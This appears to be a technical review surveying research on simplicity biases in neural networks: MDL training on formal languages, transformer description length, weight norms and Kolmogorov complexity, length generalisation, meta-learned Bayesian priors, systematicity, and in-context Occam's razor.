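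Abudy and colleagues describe two earlier studies that led up to the 2025 comparison. In 2022, Nur Lan, Roni Katzir, Emmanuel Chemla and a colleague used an MDL objective to train recurrent networks that learned several formal languages perfectly, though the search failed on a language with two kinds of bracket. In 2024, Lan, Chemla and Katzir found that LSTMs trained on aⁿbⁿ with L1 or L2 regularisation did not learn the exact rule, even when training could have reached suitable weights. Of the objectives they compared, only MDL had a minimum at the exact solution.

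A network's description length changes in jumps as its fractions change, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Abudy and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. Because they put the golden network into the starting population, their experiment tests whether the search keeps an exact solution under a given objective, not whether it can find one.

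In the table, Dyck-1 consists of balanced brackets of one kind and Dyck-2 of balanced brackets of two kinds. "Arithmetic" consists of nested sums of 1's, and Toy English has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". Each gap is the percentage by which a network's average number of bits per test string exceeds the theoretical optimum. An asterisk means the network gave some correct symbol a probability of zero. In the last column, the only constraint was a size limit of three times the golden network's length.

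| Language | Golden network | MDL network | Gap, MDL | Gap, L1 | Gap, L2 | Gap, size cap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 bits | 139 bits | 0.1% | 0.2%* | 11.4%* | 13.0%* |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 bits | 241 bits | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2%* | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 bits | 113 bits | 0.1% | 7.5%* | 10.7%* | 15.1%* |
| Dyck-2 | 579 bits | 327 bits | 2.0% | 16.1%* | 21.3%* | 12.5%* |
| Arithmetic | 967 bits | 431 bits | −0.4% | 1.0%* | 1.4%* | 7.0%* |
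| Toy English | 870 bits | 414 bits | 2.0%* | 12.6%* | 21.0%* | 39.4%* |

On aⁿbⁿ, the network from the last column encodes the training strings in 44 fewer bits than the golden network does, but its description is 291 bits longer, so the MDL objective scores it worse. L1 and L2 do not directly penalise extra units or long fractions, so the search can add both.

Only the first two languages test length generalisation, with values of n up to 1,000 beyond the largest in training. The test strings for the bracket languages have at most ten symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. Even for aⁿbⁿ, the gap barely reflects performance on long strings, because Abudy and colleagues weighted each test string by its probability. They replaced probabilities of zero with 10⁻¹⁰, so each zero assigned to a symbol that occurs adds about 33 bits. One such error on every string with more than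 twenty a's would raise the average by less than 1%. The asterisk for L1 on aⁿbⁿ is therefore more informative than the gap of 0.2%. With a gap that small, the errors must fall on strings with more than about twenty a's, and a training set of 500 strings usually contains no strings that long.

The results for Dyck-2 and Toy English qualify the claim in the paper's summary that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations. In a second experiment, which allowed changes only to weights and biases, the search found an exact Dyck-2 network of 490 bits. The inexact network in the table is 163 bits shorter and needs only about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so its total description length is lower. If that 9-bit excess grew in proportion to the data, the exact network would have the lower total only with about nineteen times as many strings. For Toy English, the inexact network is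 shorter than the exact golden network and fits the training data very slightly better, so MDL prefers it too.

The second experiment also showed that much of the damage under L1 and L2 came from allowing units to be added. With the structure fixed, their gaps were at most 0.2% on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but still 12.7% and 39.3% on Toy English.

### Starting gradient descent at the exact solution

Abudy and colleagues tested golden networks, which solve a task exactly, for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1. The networks had smooth activation functions, so gradient descent could train them. When training started from the exact weights, with L1, L2 or no penalty, the weights moved away from the golden solution in every case and test accuracy fell. Abudy and colleagues conclude that the exact solutions are not even local minima of these objectives.

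Without a penalty, the drift reduced the aⁿbⁿ network's total for the training strings only from about 1,532 bits to 1,529. A network can gain that much just by replacing the probability 0.7 with the frequency of a's in the sample, and the search under MDL made almost the same gain. The test gap rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is no sign that the network stopped counting. Its estimated description length rose from 274 bits to 5,524, but much of that increase is automatic, because even a tiny step turns a weight of 1 into a fraction like 10,003/10,000, which takes more bits to encode.

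The L1 and L2 penalties did more harm, raising the gap on Dyck-1 from 0.8% to 5.0% and 4.4% respectively and worsening the fit to the training data. One would expect this from a strong pull on the weights towards zero, and Abudy and colleagues tried only one strength (λ = 1) and one random seed. Their result shows that these penalties can move a network away from an exact solution, but not how far a weaker penalty would move it.

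### A description length for transformers

Shaw and colleagues, whose sender transmits a model and then the labels, asked what a good measure of a transformer's length would be. Any choice of prior over the weights defines such a measure, and a poor one can make a simple function expensive. They prove that there are measures for which

min over weights [length of weights + length of labels] ≤ min over programs [length of program + length of labels] + c.

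The programs on the right may use any operations but must finish within set limits on time and memory. The best transformer compresses the labels at least as well as the best of these programs, up to the constant c, which does not depend on the data or on those limits.

The proof uses a transformer as an interpreter. Its input begins with extra tokens that encode a program, and its fixed weights execute that program step by step. The number of layers grows with the time limit, and the length of the input grows with the memory limit. Under the prior, the description length is then the program's length in bits plus a constant for the interpreter.

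Like the invariance theorem, this guarantee matters only when the data are complex enough to make c negligible. It also concerns the minimum of the objective, which a training run may never reach. Ordinary training does not use such an objective, since the usual loss measures only how well the model predicts the data. Even if the loss included the length of the weights, storing each weight separately at a fixed precision would make that length grow with the size of the network, however simple the function it computes.

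Shaw and colleagues therefore constructed a version that gradient descent can train. Groups of weights share a Gaussian mixture prior, so a network has a short description if its weights cluster around a few values. The layers also share their weights. The researchers proved that this version has the same kind of guarantee, then tested it on computing the parity of strings longer than those in training. They compared training from random weights with training from weights compiled from a hand-written program.

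| Starting weights | Objective | Length of weights | Length of training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Usual loss | – | 25 bits | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 bits | 240 bits | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

All three networks classified every training string correctly. A short solution exists, and the objective favours it by a factor of more than 3,000, so the failure to find it must come from the optimiser. In a smaller network, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the prior, which had collapsed during training into a single broad bell curve, whereas the good solution has several narrow ones. Abudy and colleagues argue that gradient descent cannot fix a flawed objective, and the parity experiment shows that training can also fail with a sound objective if the optimiser searches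 poorly.

### Small weights and short programs

Developers commonly train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that small weights and short programs are closely related in one class of networks. The relation is not quite the equality of the title. Suppose every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ. Let m(f) be the smallest possible sum of absolute weights, in units of δ, among networks that compute the function f. (The result holds for sums of squares too, in units of δ².) Then

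m(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If f has a shortest program of a million bits, m(f) is therefore in the region of 50,000.

The proof converts networks to programs and programs to networks. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a network with sum m has at most m non-zero weights. Listing their positions takes about log₂ m bits each, and their values take little more. A program of about m × log₂ m bits can therefore simulate the network, so a network with small weights computes a function that has a short program. Conversely, a network can store any program in the pattern of its zero and non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight then encodes about log₂ K bits, and a fixed part of the network runs the stored program.

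Musat's theorem is compatible with the poor results of L1 and L2 on formal languages. Abudy and colleagues pointed out that L1 and L2 allow a small weight to store information in extra digits, which the fixed precision of Musat's weights prevents. The theorem also concerns networks that compute f correctly on every input. Training data cover only some inputs, and a network that memorises the training strings may need smaller weights than one that counts.

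Ordinary training meets few of the other conditions. Hardware does store weights with finite precision. But Musat's transformer applies the same block for as many steps as the computation requires and adds memory at each step, while a standard transformer has a fixed number of different layers. For weight decay to compress almost as well as the best program, its coefficient must also grow with the logarithm of the best total description length, and training must reach the global minimum, but Musat does not analyse how training proceeds.

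The relation does not carry over easily to random weights either. Musat considers ever larger looped networks whose weights come independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost none of these networks produces any output. If it grows without limit, almost none has small weights, and it is an open question whether such networks favour short programs. This is compatible with the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured in untrained networks, because those networks had no loops.

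### Short programs in a transformer's own language

Turing machines are an awkward way to describe what a transformer does easily. RASP, a small programming language published in 2021, has operations that correspond to those of a transformer's layers. In 2023, Zhou and others conjectured that transformers tend to extrapolate to longer inputs when a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, solves the task at every length. This is a simplicity hypothesis that uses a description language suited to the learner. Chen and colleagues report that RASP variants have predicted length generalisation well. They also proved that, for a simple one-layer class of such programs, their ideal learner needs training strings no longer than roughly the square of the target program's numerical precision.

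Sorting a list of numbers has a short RASP-L program. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, mostly between 1 and 256. One layer is enough for this task. When the researchers switched off the attention in the second layer after training, some networks still sorted perfectly, and the others failed almost completely. The networks that still sorted, which they call single-stage, did not extrapolate to longer lists, while the two-stage networks, which needed both layers, extrapolated almost perfectly.

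The difference has to do with numbers that are close together. When a list has 16 of the 256 possible numbers, the integer after any given number is also in the list only about 6% of the time. With 128 numbers, it is there about half the time, and a list of all 256 has no gaps. Single-stage networks could not sort consecutive integers even in short lists, but such runs are so rare there that the networks' measured accuracy was still perfect. They had learned an approximation that worked at the training length.

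In the two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handled small gaps and the second large ones. Gatmiry and colleagues also found signs that the first layer gives the second an upper limit on the next number, which narrows its search. On inputs eight times as long as those in training, the first layer spread its attention over about three candidates in two-stage networks and about nine in single-stage ones.

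Both kinds of network had the same training data and objective. In one set of runs, with numbers up to 128, 26% of the networks became two-stage when both layers started with weights of the same scale (0.01). All of them did when only the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when only the first layer's was raised to 0.012. A short program for the task exists in every case, so its existence cannot predict what a particular run will learn. The conjecture may still hold as a claim about which tasks transformers can extrapolate on.

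The number of layers does not predict extrapolation either. On the task of finding the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks extrapolated better. The two-stage networks failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists. On a third task, making change with coins, two-stage networks again tended to do better, though the division was less clear. In the first two tasks, extrapolation depended on whether the cases that a solution gets wrong become more common as inputs get longer. No measure of the solution's length can capture this, because it also depends on the data.

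### When the shorter rule reads too much

Hahn and Rofin found that writing out intermediate steps makes parity much easier for transformers. But the extra steps also give the network more material from which to build a wrong rule. Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model read the whole written-out calculation, or trace, before predicting each token. The other, a recursive model, worked on each subproblem in a fresh context and passed back only the answer. Both trained on the same calculations, which were up to 595 tokens long.

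| Trace length, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The learner that reads the full trace could in principle do what the recursive model does. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer can pick out the current subproblem from the trace with a few more layers and a constant factor more weights. Both learners therefore have a good short solution, and both were nearly perfect on new calculations of lengths seen in training.

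A further theorem shows how a preference for short rules can go wrong here. Suppose the right answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem's own text, and some rule that reads the whole trace fits the training data and is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the subproblem. Then this rule must change its answer to at least one training subproblem when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise it would still fit when applied to each subproblem alone, so it would be a fitting rule that reads only the subproblem, and it could not be shorter than all such rules.

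To test whether transformers adopt such rules, Yang and colleagues added shortcuts to the training data. In one case, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. The whole-trace learner scored 100% on new examples where the two values still matched. When they no longer matched, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the inner value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which could not see that value when it gave the final answer, still scored 87.3%. In another case, the answer could be identified during training by whether it appeared at an even or odd position in the trace. When this was no longer true, the whole-trace learner still followed the position 90.3% of the time.

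These tests identify the learned rule by its predictions, so they do not show whether the network learned it because it was short or because it was easy to extract. The recursive model's advantage also depends on its designers, who specified where each subproblem begins and ends. The model lost accuracy on the longest traces, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

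## Training a network to have the grammar's prior

Researchers can also try to give a network a bias they choose. Marinescu and colleagues did this with the prior of Rational Rules. They sampled rules from the grammar, turned each rule into a small labelled task, and searched for starting weights from which a network could learn any such task in a few steps of gradient descent. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) introduced this method in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. It is a form of meta-learning, in which a system practises on many tasks so that it can learn new ones from few examples.

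### An inner and an outer loop

Both teams searched for the starting weights with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017. In the inner loop, a copy of the network begins with the current starting weights θ and trains briefly on the labelled examples of one task. The outer loop measures the trained copy's error on test examples of the same task, discards the copy, and adjusts θ so that the next copy would do better. With one inner step per task, MAML looks for the θ that minimises

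Σᵢ Vᵢ(θ − α∇Tᵢ(θ)),

where the sum runs over the sampled tasks, Tᵢ is the error on the training examples of task i, Vᵢ is the error on its test examples, and α is the size of the inner step. The gradient ∇Tᵢ lists how fast the training error changes with each weight.

Because MAML measures the error after the inner step, it can arrive at different initial weights from ordinary training. Suppose a network has a single weight, θ, and two tasks, and that each task's training and test errors are the same function of θ. The error is θ²/2 on task A and 9(θ − 1)²/2 on task B. With α = 0.1, one step covers 10% of the distance to A's best weight (0) and 90% of the distance to B's (1). Ordinary training on both tasks gives θ = 0.9, whereas MAML gives θ = 0.1, which is close to A's best weight because a step makes so little progress towards it. After one step, the total error is 0.04 starting from 0.1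 and 0.33 starting from 0.9.

### The nine drawings again

For each of 10,000 concepts, Marinescu and colleagues drew production probabilities at random and then used them to draw a rule, as the averaged prior requires. Each concept had a training set of up to 20 examples drawn from the sixteen objects and a test set of all sixteen. The researchers flipped each label with probability e^(−b)/(1 + e^(−b)), which is 27% at b = 1 and 12% at b = 2. A correct label is then e^b times as probable as a wrong one, so each exception lowers a rule's likelihood by the same factor as in Rational Rules. The network was a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below.

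They then trained the network on the nine labelled drawings from Medin and Schaffer's experiment. The table gives the probability of "member" for each of the seven unseen drawings, with b = 1 for Rational Rules and b = 2 for the prior-trained network. The standard network has the same design but starts with random weights.

| Unseen object | People | Rational Rules | Prior-trained network | Standard network |
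|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 0110 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 1100 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0111 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 1101 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 1010 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 1011 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Over all sixteen drawings, the prior-trained network's answers have an R² of 0.95 with people's answers and 0.92 with those of Rational Rules. Rational Rules has a higher R² with people (0.98), but the network's answers are slightly closer to people's because they are less extreme. They differ from people's by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for Rational Rules.

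These averages are weak evidence that the network acquired a prior over rules, since a points system with four weights fits them just as well. Two other results are harder to explain with a points system. Of Medin and Schwanenflugel's two concepts, the network, like people, made fewer errors on the one that no points system can separate. It also reproduced the human order of difficulty for the six types of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, though at b = 1 and b = 2 type II was harder for it than type III. Rational Rules shows this reversal only at b = 1.

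The network also models the course of learning more naturally. Rational Rules needs a separate calculation, with a higher b, for each stage. Marinescu and colleagues took one network, meta-trained at b = 1, and trained it on the same examples for up to eight passes. Its errors on the six types followed much the same pattern as when they raised b.

The standard network is a poor comparison because its weights evidently barely changed in the few training steps it was given. It answered 0.52 to every drawing, including the nine whose labels it had just seen. If it had learned only that five of the nine were members, it would have answered 0.56. Mingard and colleagues trained networks from random weights until the networks classified 64 Boolean examples correctly, and those networks generalised well on simple targets. A network that starts from random weights therefore needs more training, and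 we cannot tell from the 0.52 which rule it would eventually learn. A fairer test would train many standard networks until they fitted the nine labels as well as the prior-trained one does, and average their answers.

### Rules too rare to appear in the sample

The prior-trained network did much worse on the 1982 concept whose members all have matching values on features 3 and 4. At b = 7, its R² with people late in learning was 0.56, against 0.95 for Rational Rules. Even 0.56 overstates the fit, because it depends on the eight objects whose labels the network had been given. Among the eight unseen objects, people accepted the four that fit the rule 64% to 66% of the time and the other four 27% to 36% of the time. The network gave the first four probabilities of 14% to 38% and the other four 53% to 79%, so it favoured the wrong answer for every unseen object. It accepted 1110 and 1101 and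 rejected 0000 and 0011, as a learner would if it had memorised the labels but still judged new objects by features 1 and 2.

Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the network saw too few rules like this one in meta-training, and the grammar's probabilities support this explanation. With the "top" productions, each of the eight orderings of the rule "features 3 and 4 are both 1, or both 0" has a prior of 1/1,360,800. A sample of 10,000 concepts would therefore contain the rule 0.06 times on average, not counting padded versions. The twelve concepts that require two features to match or to differ would together appear about 0.7 times, compared with about 2,500 times for single-feature rules.

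Rational Rules can still infer the matching rule, because it can calculate the posterior of any formula, however improbable. The network has to extrapolate from its training tasks. It handled Type II, which has the same form as the matching rule, but that experiment has no unseen objects. Sampling more concepts would help slowly, because ten million samples would include the 1982 rule only about 59 times, alongside 2.5 million single-feature rules.

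### Formal languages and English

McCoy and Griffiths had already applied the method to language. Their prior resembles the one in *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022), where a Bayesian learner infers short programs that generate the strings it is given. The primitives include joining strings, choosing between them, and "plus", which repeats a string one or more times. McCoy and Griffiths sampled languages from their prior and meta-trained LSTMs for 25,000 rounds of the outer loop to predict the next symbol.

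On 56 test languages, the prior-trained LSTMs needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while standard LSTMs needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, while the LSTMs took at most two and a half minutes. Transformers acquired the bias less well, and McCoy and Griffiths attribute this to the transformers' difficulty with some of the mechanisms behind the primitives.

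The speed made it possible to train the same networks on about 8.5 million words of English that parents spoke to children, far more than the Bayesian learner could handle. On the full text, the distilled prior lowered perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, only from 19.75 to 19.67. The prior helped more when data were scarce. In a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

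Prior-trained networks also generally did better on deeply nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". One would expect this from the grammar's primitives, because such phrases resemble the repetition that "plus" produces. On one set of grammatical tests, the advantage disappeared without the items on nesting (73.3% correct against 73.2%). This suggests that the network acquired some of the grammar's primitives, which is different from acquiring its preference for short rules.

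### Short rules or useful parts

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, changed the prior and kept the rest of the method to test whether meta-training transfers the prior to a network. They generated 5,000 formal languages and meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on languages with short descriptions and others mostly on languages with longer ones. If meta-training transfers the prior, the second group should generalise worse. The two groups did about equally well on nine test languages, and both did much better than networks with random starting weights.

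Meta-training on a single language could work as well as meta-training on all 5,000 if that language required a useful mechanism, as aⁿbⁿcⁿ requires counting. A language that a finite automaton can recognise gave little or no benefit. GRUs, which cannot learn to count in the way LSTMs can, gained nothing from meta-training on the same data. Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training gives the network mechanisms such as counters, which later training can find quickly, rather than a preference for simplicity.

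The evidence for mechanisms is indirect because they did not look for counters inside the networks. Their test of the prior also has a gap, since overall accuracy reveals a preference for short rules only if the training strings fit both a short rule and a long one, as a, aa and aaa fit both "any number of a's" and "one to three a's". Still, they ran a control that the concept-learning study lacks. Marinescu and colleagues did not meta-train a network on long formulas, so nobody knows how much of their network's resemblance to people depends on the preference for short ones.

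### How long a starting point acts as a prior

McCoy and Griffiths justify their use of MAML by citing a 2018 result by Erin Grant and others, which interprets MAML as a form of Bayesian inference. In the single-weight example, each step on task A covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the best weight. After one step, the weight is exactly where a Bayesian learner would put it if the learner's prior were a bell curve centred on the starting weight and counted nine times as much as the data. After ten steps, the equivalent prior counts about half as much as the data, and after fifty steps, about 0.5% as much.

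Good initial weights can act as a prior, but only while training is short. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, by Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), makes this point. The error that the network minimises on a new language contains no term for the prior, and nothing in MAML determines when to stop training. McCoy and Griffiths trained for 6 to 15 passes, depending on the amount of data. When Well and colleagues trained one of the published networks for 55 passes, it overfitted on all 56 languages, most visibly on those with the greatest variety of strings. They also point out that Grant's result assumes linear regression and a bell-curve prior over weights, and that even where such a prior exists, it need not match the grammar's prior over rules.

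Rational Rules can also count each pass over the examples as new evidence, so overfitting with repetition does not by itself distinguish the network from every Bayesian learner. But a Bayesian learner can instead count each example once, however long it computes. In the network, the number of steps determines both how thoroughly it searches and how much weight the evidence gets.

The score that McCoy and Griffiths used also missed some failures, because it compares only the 25 most frequent strings, many of which appear in the training data. Well and colleagues tested aⁿbⁿ up to n = 1,000. After training on 1,000 strings with n no higher than 16, the network had a perfect score but predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38, whereas the rule that the Bayesian learner infers works for every n.

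The network did more than memorise its training strings, though. Trained on ten strings with n no higher than 4, it was correct up to n = 51. Trained on 100,000 strings with n as high as 37, it was correct only up to n = 45. A counter that gradually loses accuracy would behave like this, so the results fit Goodale and colleagues' account better than a prior over exact programs.

### Learning to combine words

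*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) used a different kind of meta-learning to address an objection to neural networks that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised in 1988. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". Systems that build both sentences from the same symbols explain this, but a network could in principle learn to handle one sentence and not the other.

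Lake and Baroni trained transformers on a stream of different artificial languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations. For example, if "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "repeat three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. Each input contained several worked examples and a new phrase to interpret. The weights stayed fixed during testing, so the network had to infer the new language from the examples in its input. Lake and Baroni found that, of the seven models they compared with people, only theirs was both as systematic and as flexible as human learners. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) has since extended the method to abstract puzzles about shapes on a grid.

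Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, retested the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the main experiment's three operations, generated 100 new phrases, and tested each phrase with every pairing of words and colours. The network interpreted 51 phrases correctly under all pairings and 25 under none. On one phrase, the network's accuracy was 62% when the test word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, although the choice of colour is arbitrary.

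In meta-training, operations produced between two and eight discs. The network could then learn a word for "repeat eight times", with some loss of accuracy, but not one for "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any operations that produced four discs, those networks could not reliably learn "repeat four times" either.

The network failed in two different ways. Nine repetitions never occurred in the training distribution its designers chose, so an ideal Bayesian learner with exactly that distribution as its prior would also reject the rule, giving it a probability of zero. A prior based on description length would not drop to zero between eight and nine, because "nine" takes hardly more bits to write than "eight". The 25 phrases that the network never interpreted correctly are stronger evidence against the claim of systematicity, because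 they use the operations and word types it was trained on. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new problems, but they doubt that people would fail in the same way.

### Whether the network is only an implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might behave systematically, but held that it would then be implementing a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits implement its programs, and that the symbols would explain its behaviour. This objection applies directly to distilled priors, because every task the network practised on came from Goodman and colleagues' grammar. If the network then behaves like Rational Rules, it seems to be only another way to run the same model.

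McCoy and Griffiths reply with a distinction drawn by the neuroscientist David Marr. An explanation of the mind can specify what problem it solves and what counts as a solution (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), or the physical system that carries out the procedure (the implementation level). Bayesian models are usually meant for the computational level, where they describe which hypotheses people favour without specifying whether people have formulas in their heads. A network that favours the same hypotheses is one candidate for the algorithmic level, and a random walk through formulas is another. Griffiths and colleagues add that meta-learning makes a network favour these hypotheses without changing its architecture or its reliance on gradient descent.

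The reply refutes the claim that the behaviour requires explicit symbols, but it doesn't explain where the prior comes from. McCoy and Griffiths say that they use meta-learning as a tool, not as an account of how people acquired their biases. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) similarly distinguishes a single systematic network, which would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, from a training method that reliably produced such networks, which would. The paper finds that Lake and Baroni's method does not yet reliably produce them.

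Some networks seem to acquire parts that correspond to the parts of a rule. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, meta-trained transformers to produce sequences that alternate between two tokens, such as "5 42 5 42". Here θ[5,42] denotes all the network's weights after it has adapted to that pair. The combination θ[1,5] + θ[2,6] − θ[2,5] gave a network that produced sequences alternating between 1 and 6, although it had never trained on them. This works exactly if adapting to a pair shifts the weights by one amount for the first token plus another for the second, because the shifts for 2 and 5 then cancel. The effect was much weaker in networks with random or ordinarily pre-trained starting weights. The domain is simple, with two independent slots, but the network has no symbols for the slots, and the structure appears only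 in how its weights change.

How much such a network adds to the grammar depends on where the two disagree. The network matches people slightly better than Rational Rules does on the nine drawings, and much worse on the 1982 concept. If it matched Rational Rules everywhere, the grammar would explain its behaviour, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection would be fair. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), Brenden Lake and colleagues deliberately let a network depart from a Bayesian model. They first train it to imitate the model, then train it further on people's responses, and stop when its predictions of new responses no longer improve.

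## Rule learning from examples in a language model's prompt

Unlike the meta-trained networks, an ordinary language model has not been trained on tasks chosen by researchers. Its training text is full of logical words and descriptions of categories, but nobody specified which rules it should favour. Researchers can still test it much as they test people, by putting labelled examples in the prompt and asking about a new object. The weights stay fixed during the test, so any preference for short rules that the model shows must already be in them.

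### Accuracy on harder concepts

Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, taught language models an invented word, "bnik". In a typical example, there are 15 apples, Alice has 10 of them, and she is said to have "bnik of the apples". Each prompt contained ten positive examples, ten negative ones and a new case to judge. The hidden concepts came from a small grammar with comparisons, multiplication by fractions, "and" and "or". The researchers sorted the concepts into five classes by the number of operators in the shortest formula. "Fewer than 5" needs one operator and "between 5 and 10" needs three.

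They tested two sizes each of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, both released in 2024, on 18 concepts per class and 1,000 prompts per concept. Average accuracy fell from 90% on the simplest class to 74% on the most complex for Qwen2-72B, and from 83% to 66% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 50% for guessing.

The correlations between complexity and accuracy range from −0.85 to −0.96, but Wang and colleagues computed them from only five points per model, each the average of a class of 18 concepts. Averaging removes most of the variation among concepts of equal length, so the correlations do not measure how well length predicts the difficulty of a single concept. The correlation for Qwen2-72B is also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065).

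A learner without rules could produce the same decline. If it copied the label of the example with the nearest number, it would make most of its errors near the boundaries between "yes" and "no". The rule "between 5 and 10" has two such boundaries, while "fewer than 5" has one.

The experiment also measures how difficult a concept is to learn, not which rule the model chooses when several fit the examples. Suppose a prompt contained only two examples, 10 apples out of 15 (yes) and 3 out of 10 (no). Both "more than 5", which uses one operator, and "more than half", which uses two, fit these examples. The rules give different answers for 10 apples out of 20, so the model's answer to that case would show which rule it had used. Wang and colleagues scored answers only against the concept that had generated the examples.

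### Sequences that fit two hypotheses

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, directly tested how models choose between a simpler and a richer hypothesis. They trained small transformers on sequences from two kinds of random process, order-1 and order-3 Markov chains. The probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current symbol in an order-1 chain, and on the last three symbols in an order-3 chain. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference, so the richer hypothesis can fit any sequence that the simpler one fits.

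In half of the training sequences, the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the current symbol (order-1), and in the other half they depended on the last three symbols (order-3). Each sequence had new random probabilities. On a new sequence of 300 symbols, a transformer could predict the next symbol from what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, or from what had followed the last three symbols. After enough training, it used the current symbol on order-1 sequences and the last three on order-3 sequences.

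Deora and colleagues found the same preference in linear regression. Each example paired a list of numbers with a label, which was a weighted sum of either all the numbers or only the first half. With 20 numbers per list and 15 examples, some weighting of all 20 numbers will fit any labels perfectly. When the labels depended on only the first ten numbers, the transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the ten-number solution. A third experiment, with two nested context-free grammars, gave a similar result.

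### Why the richer hypothesis pays a penalty

Deora and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule. If s is the order of the chain and X the sequence so far, the best prediction is

P(next symbol | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) × P(next symbol | X, s).

Both orders were equally common in training, so their priors cancel. P(s | X) is then proportional to P(X | s), the probability of the sequence averaged over all chains of order s.

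A small example shows how this average penalises the richer hypothesis. Suppose there are three symbols, a, b and c, and b has followed a all eight times that a has occurred. A chain of order 1 has one unknown set of probabilities for what follows a. If all possible sets are equally plausible, the average probability of eight b's is 2! × 8!/10!, or 1/45. A chain of order 2 has a separate set for each symbol that can come before a. If four of the eight a's came after b and four after c, each group of four has an average probability of 2! × 4!/6!, or 1/15, and both together have 1/225. The simpler hypothesis is five times as probable, although both hypotheses include a chain in which b always follows a.

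Goodman and colleagues used the same formula to average over the production probabilities of their grammar. In Rational Rules, the preference for short rules is part of the prior, whereas the two hypotheses in this example have equal priors and the preference for the simpler one comes from the likelihood. The order-2 hypothesis spreads its probability over many chains in which the earlier symbol matters, and the data rule out most of them.

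For a long sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of V, Deora and colleagues use the approximation

ln P(X | s) ≈ ln P(X | best chain of order s) − [Vˢ(V − 1)/2] × ln T.

The bracket is half the number of free probabilities in the chain. With V = 3, the chain has 6 free probabilities at order 1 and 54 at order 3, so at T = 300 the penalties are about 17 and 154. The true difference is smaller, because the approximation assumes that every context occurs many times, but each of the 27 three-symbol contexts occurs only about eleven times in a sequence of this length. If the process has order 3, the gain from the better fit grows in proportion to T, while the penalty grows only with ln T, so enough data will always favour the order-3 hypothesis.

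Bayesian inference favours the simpler hypothesis even more strongly in the regression task. With more than ten examples, the first ten numbers would almost never fit the labels perfectly if the labels depended on all 20, so a perfect fit is overwhelming evidence for the simpler hypothesis.

### A preference learned from the mixture

The transformers' preference for the simpler solution depended on having simple tasks in their training. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains and tested them on order-1 sequences, the networks still used the last three symbols. Networks trained only on regressions with all d numbers likewise failed to find the simpler solution. These results fit the theory, since a Bayesian learner whose prior excluded the simpler class would do the same.

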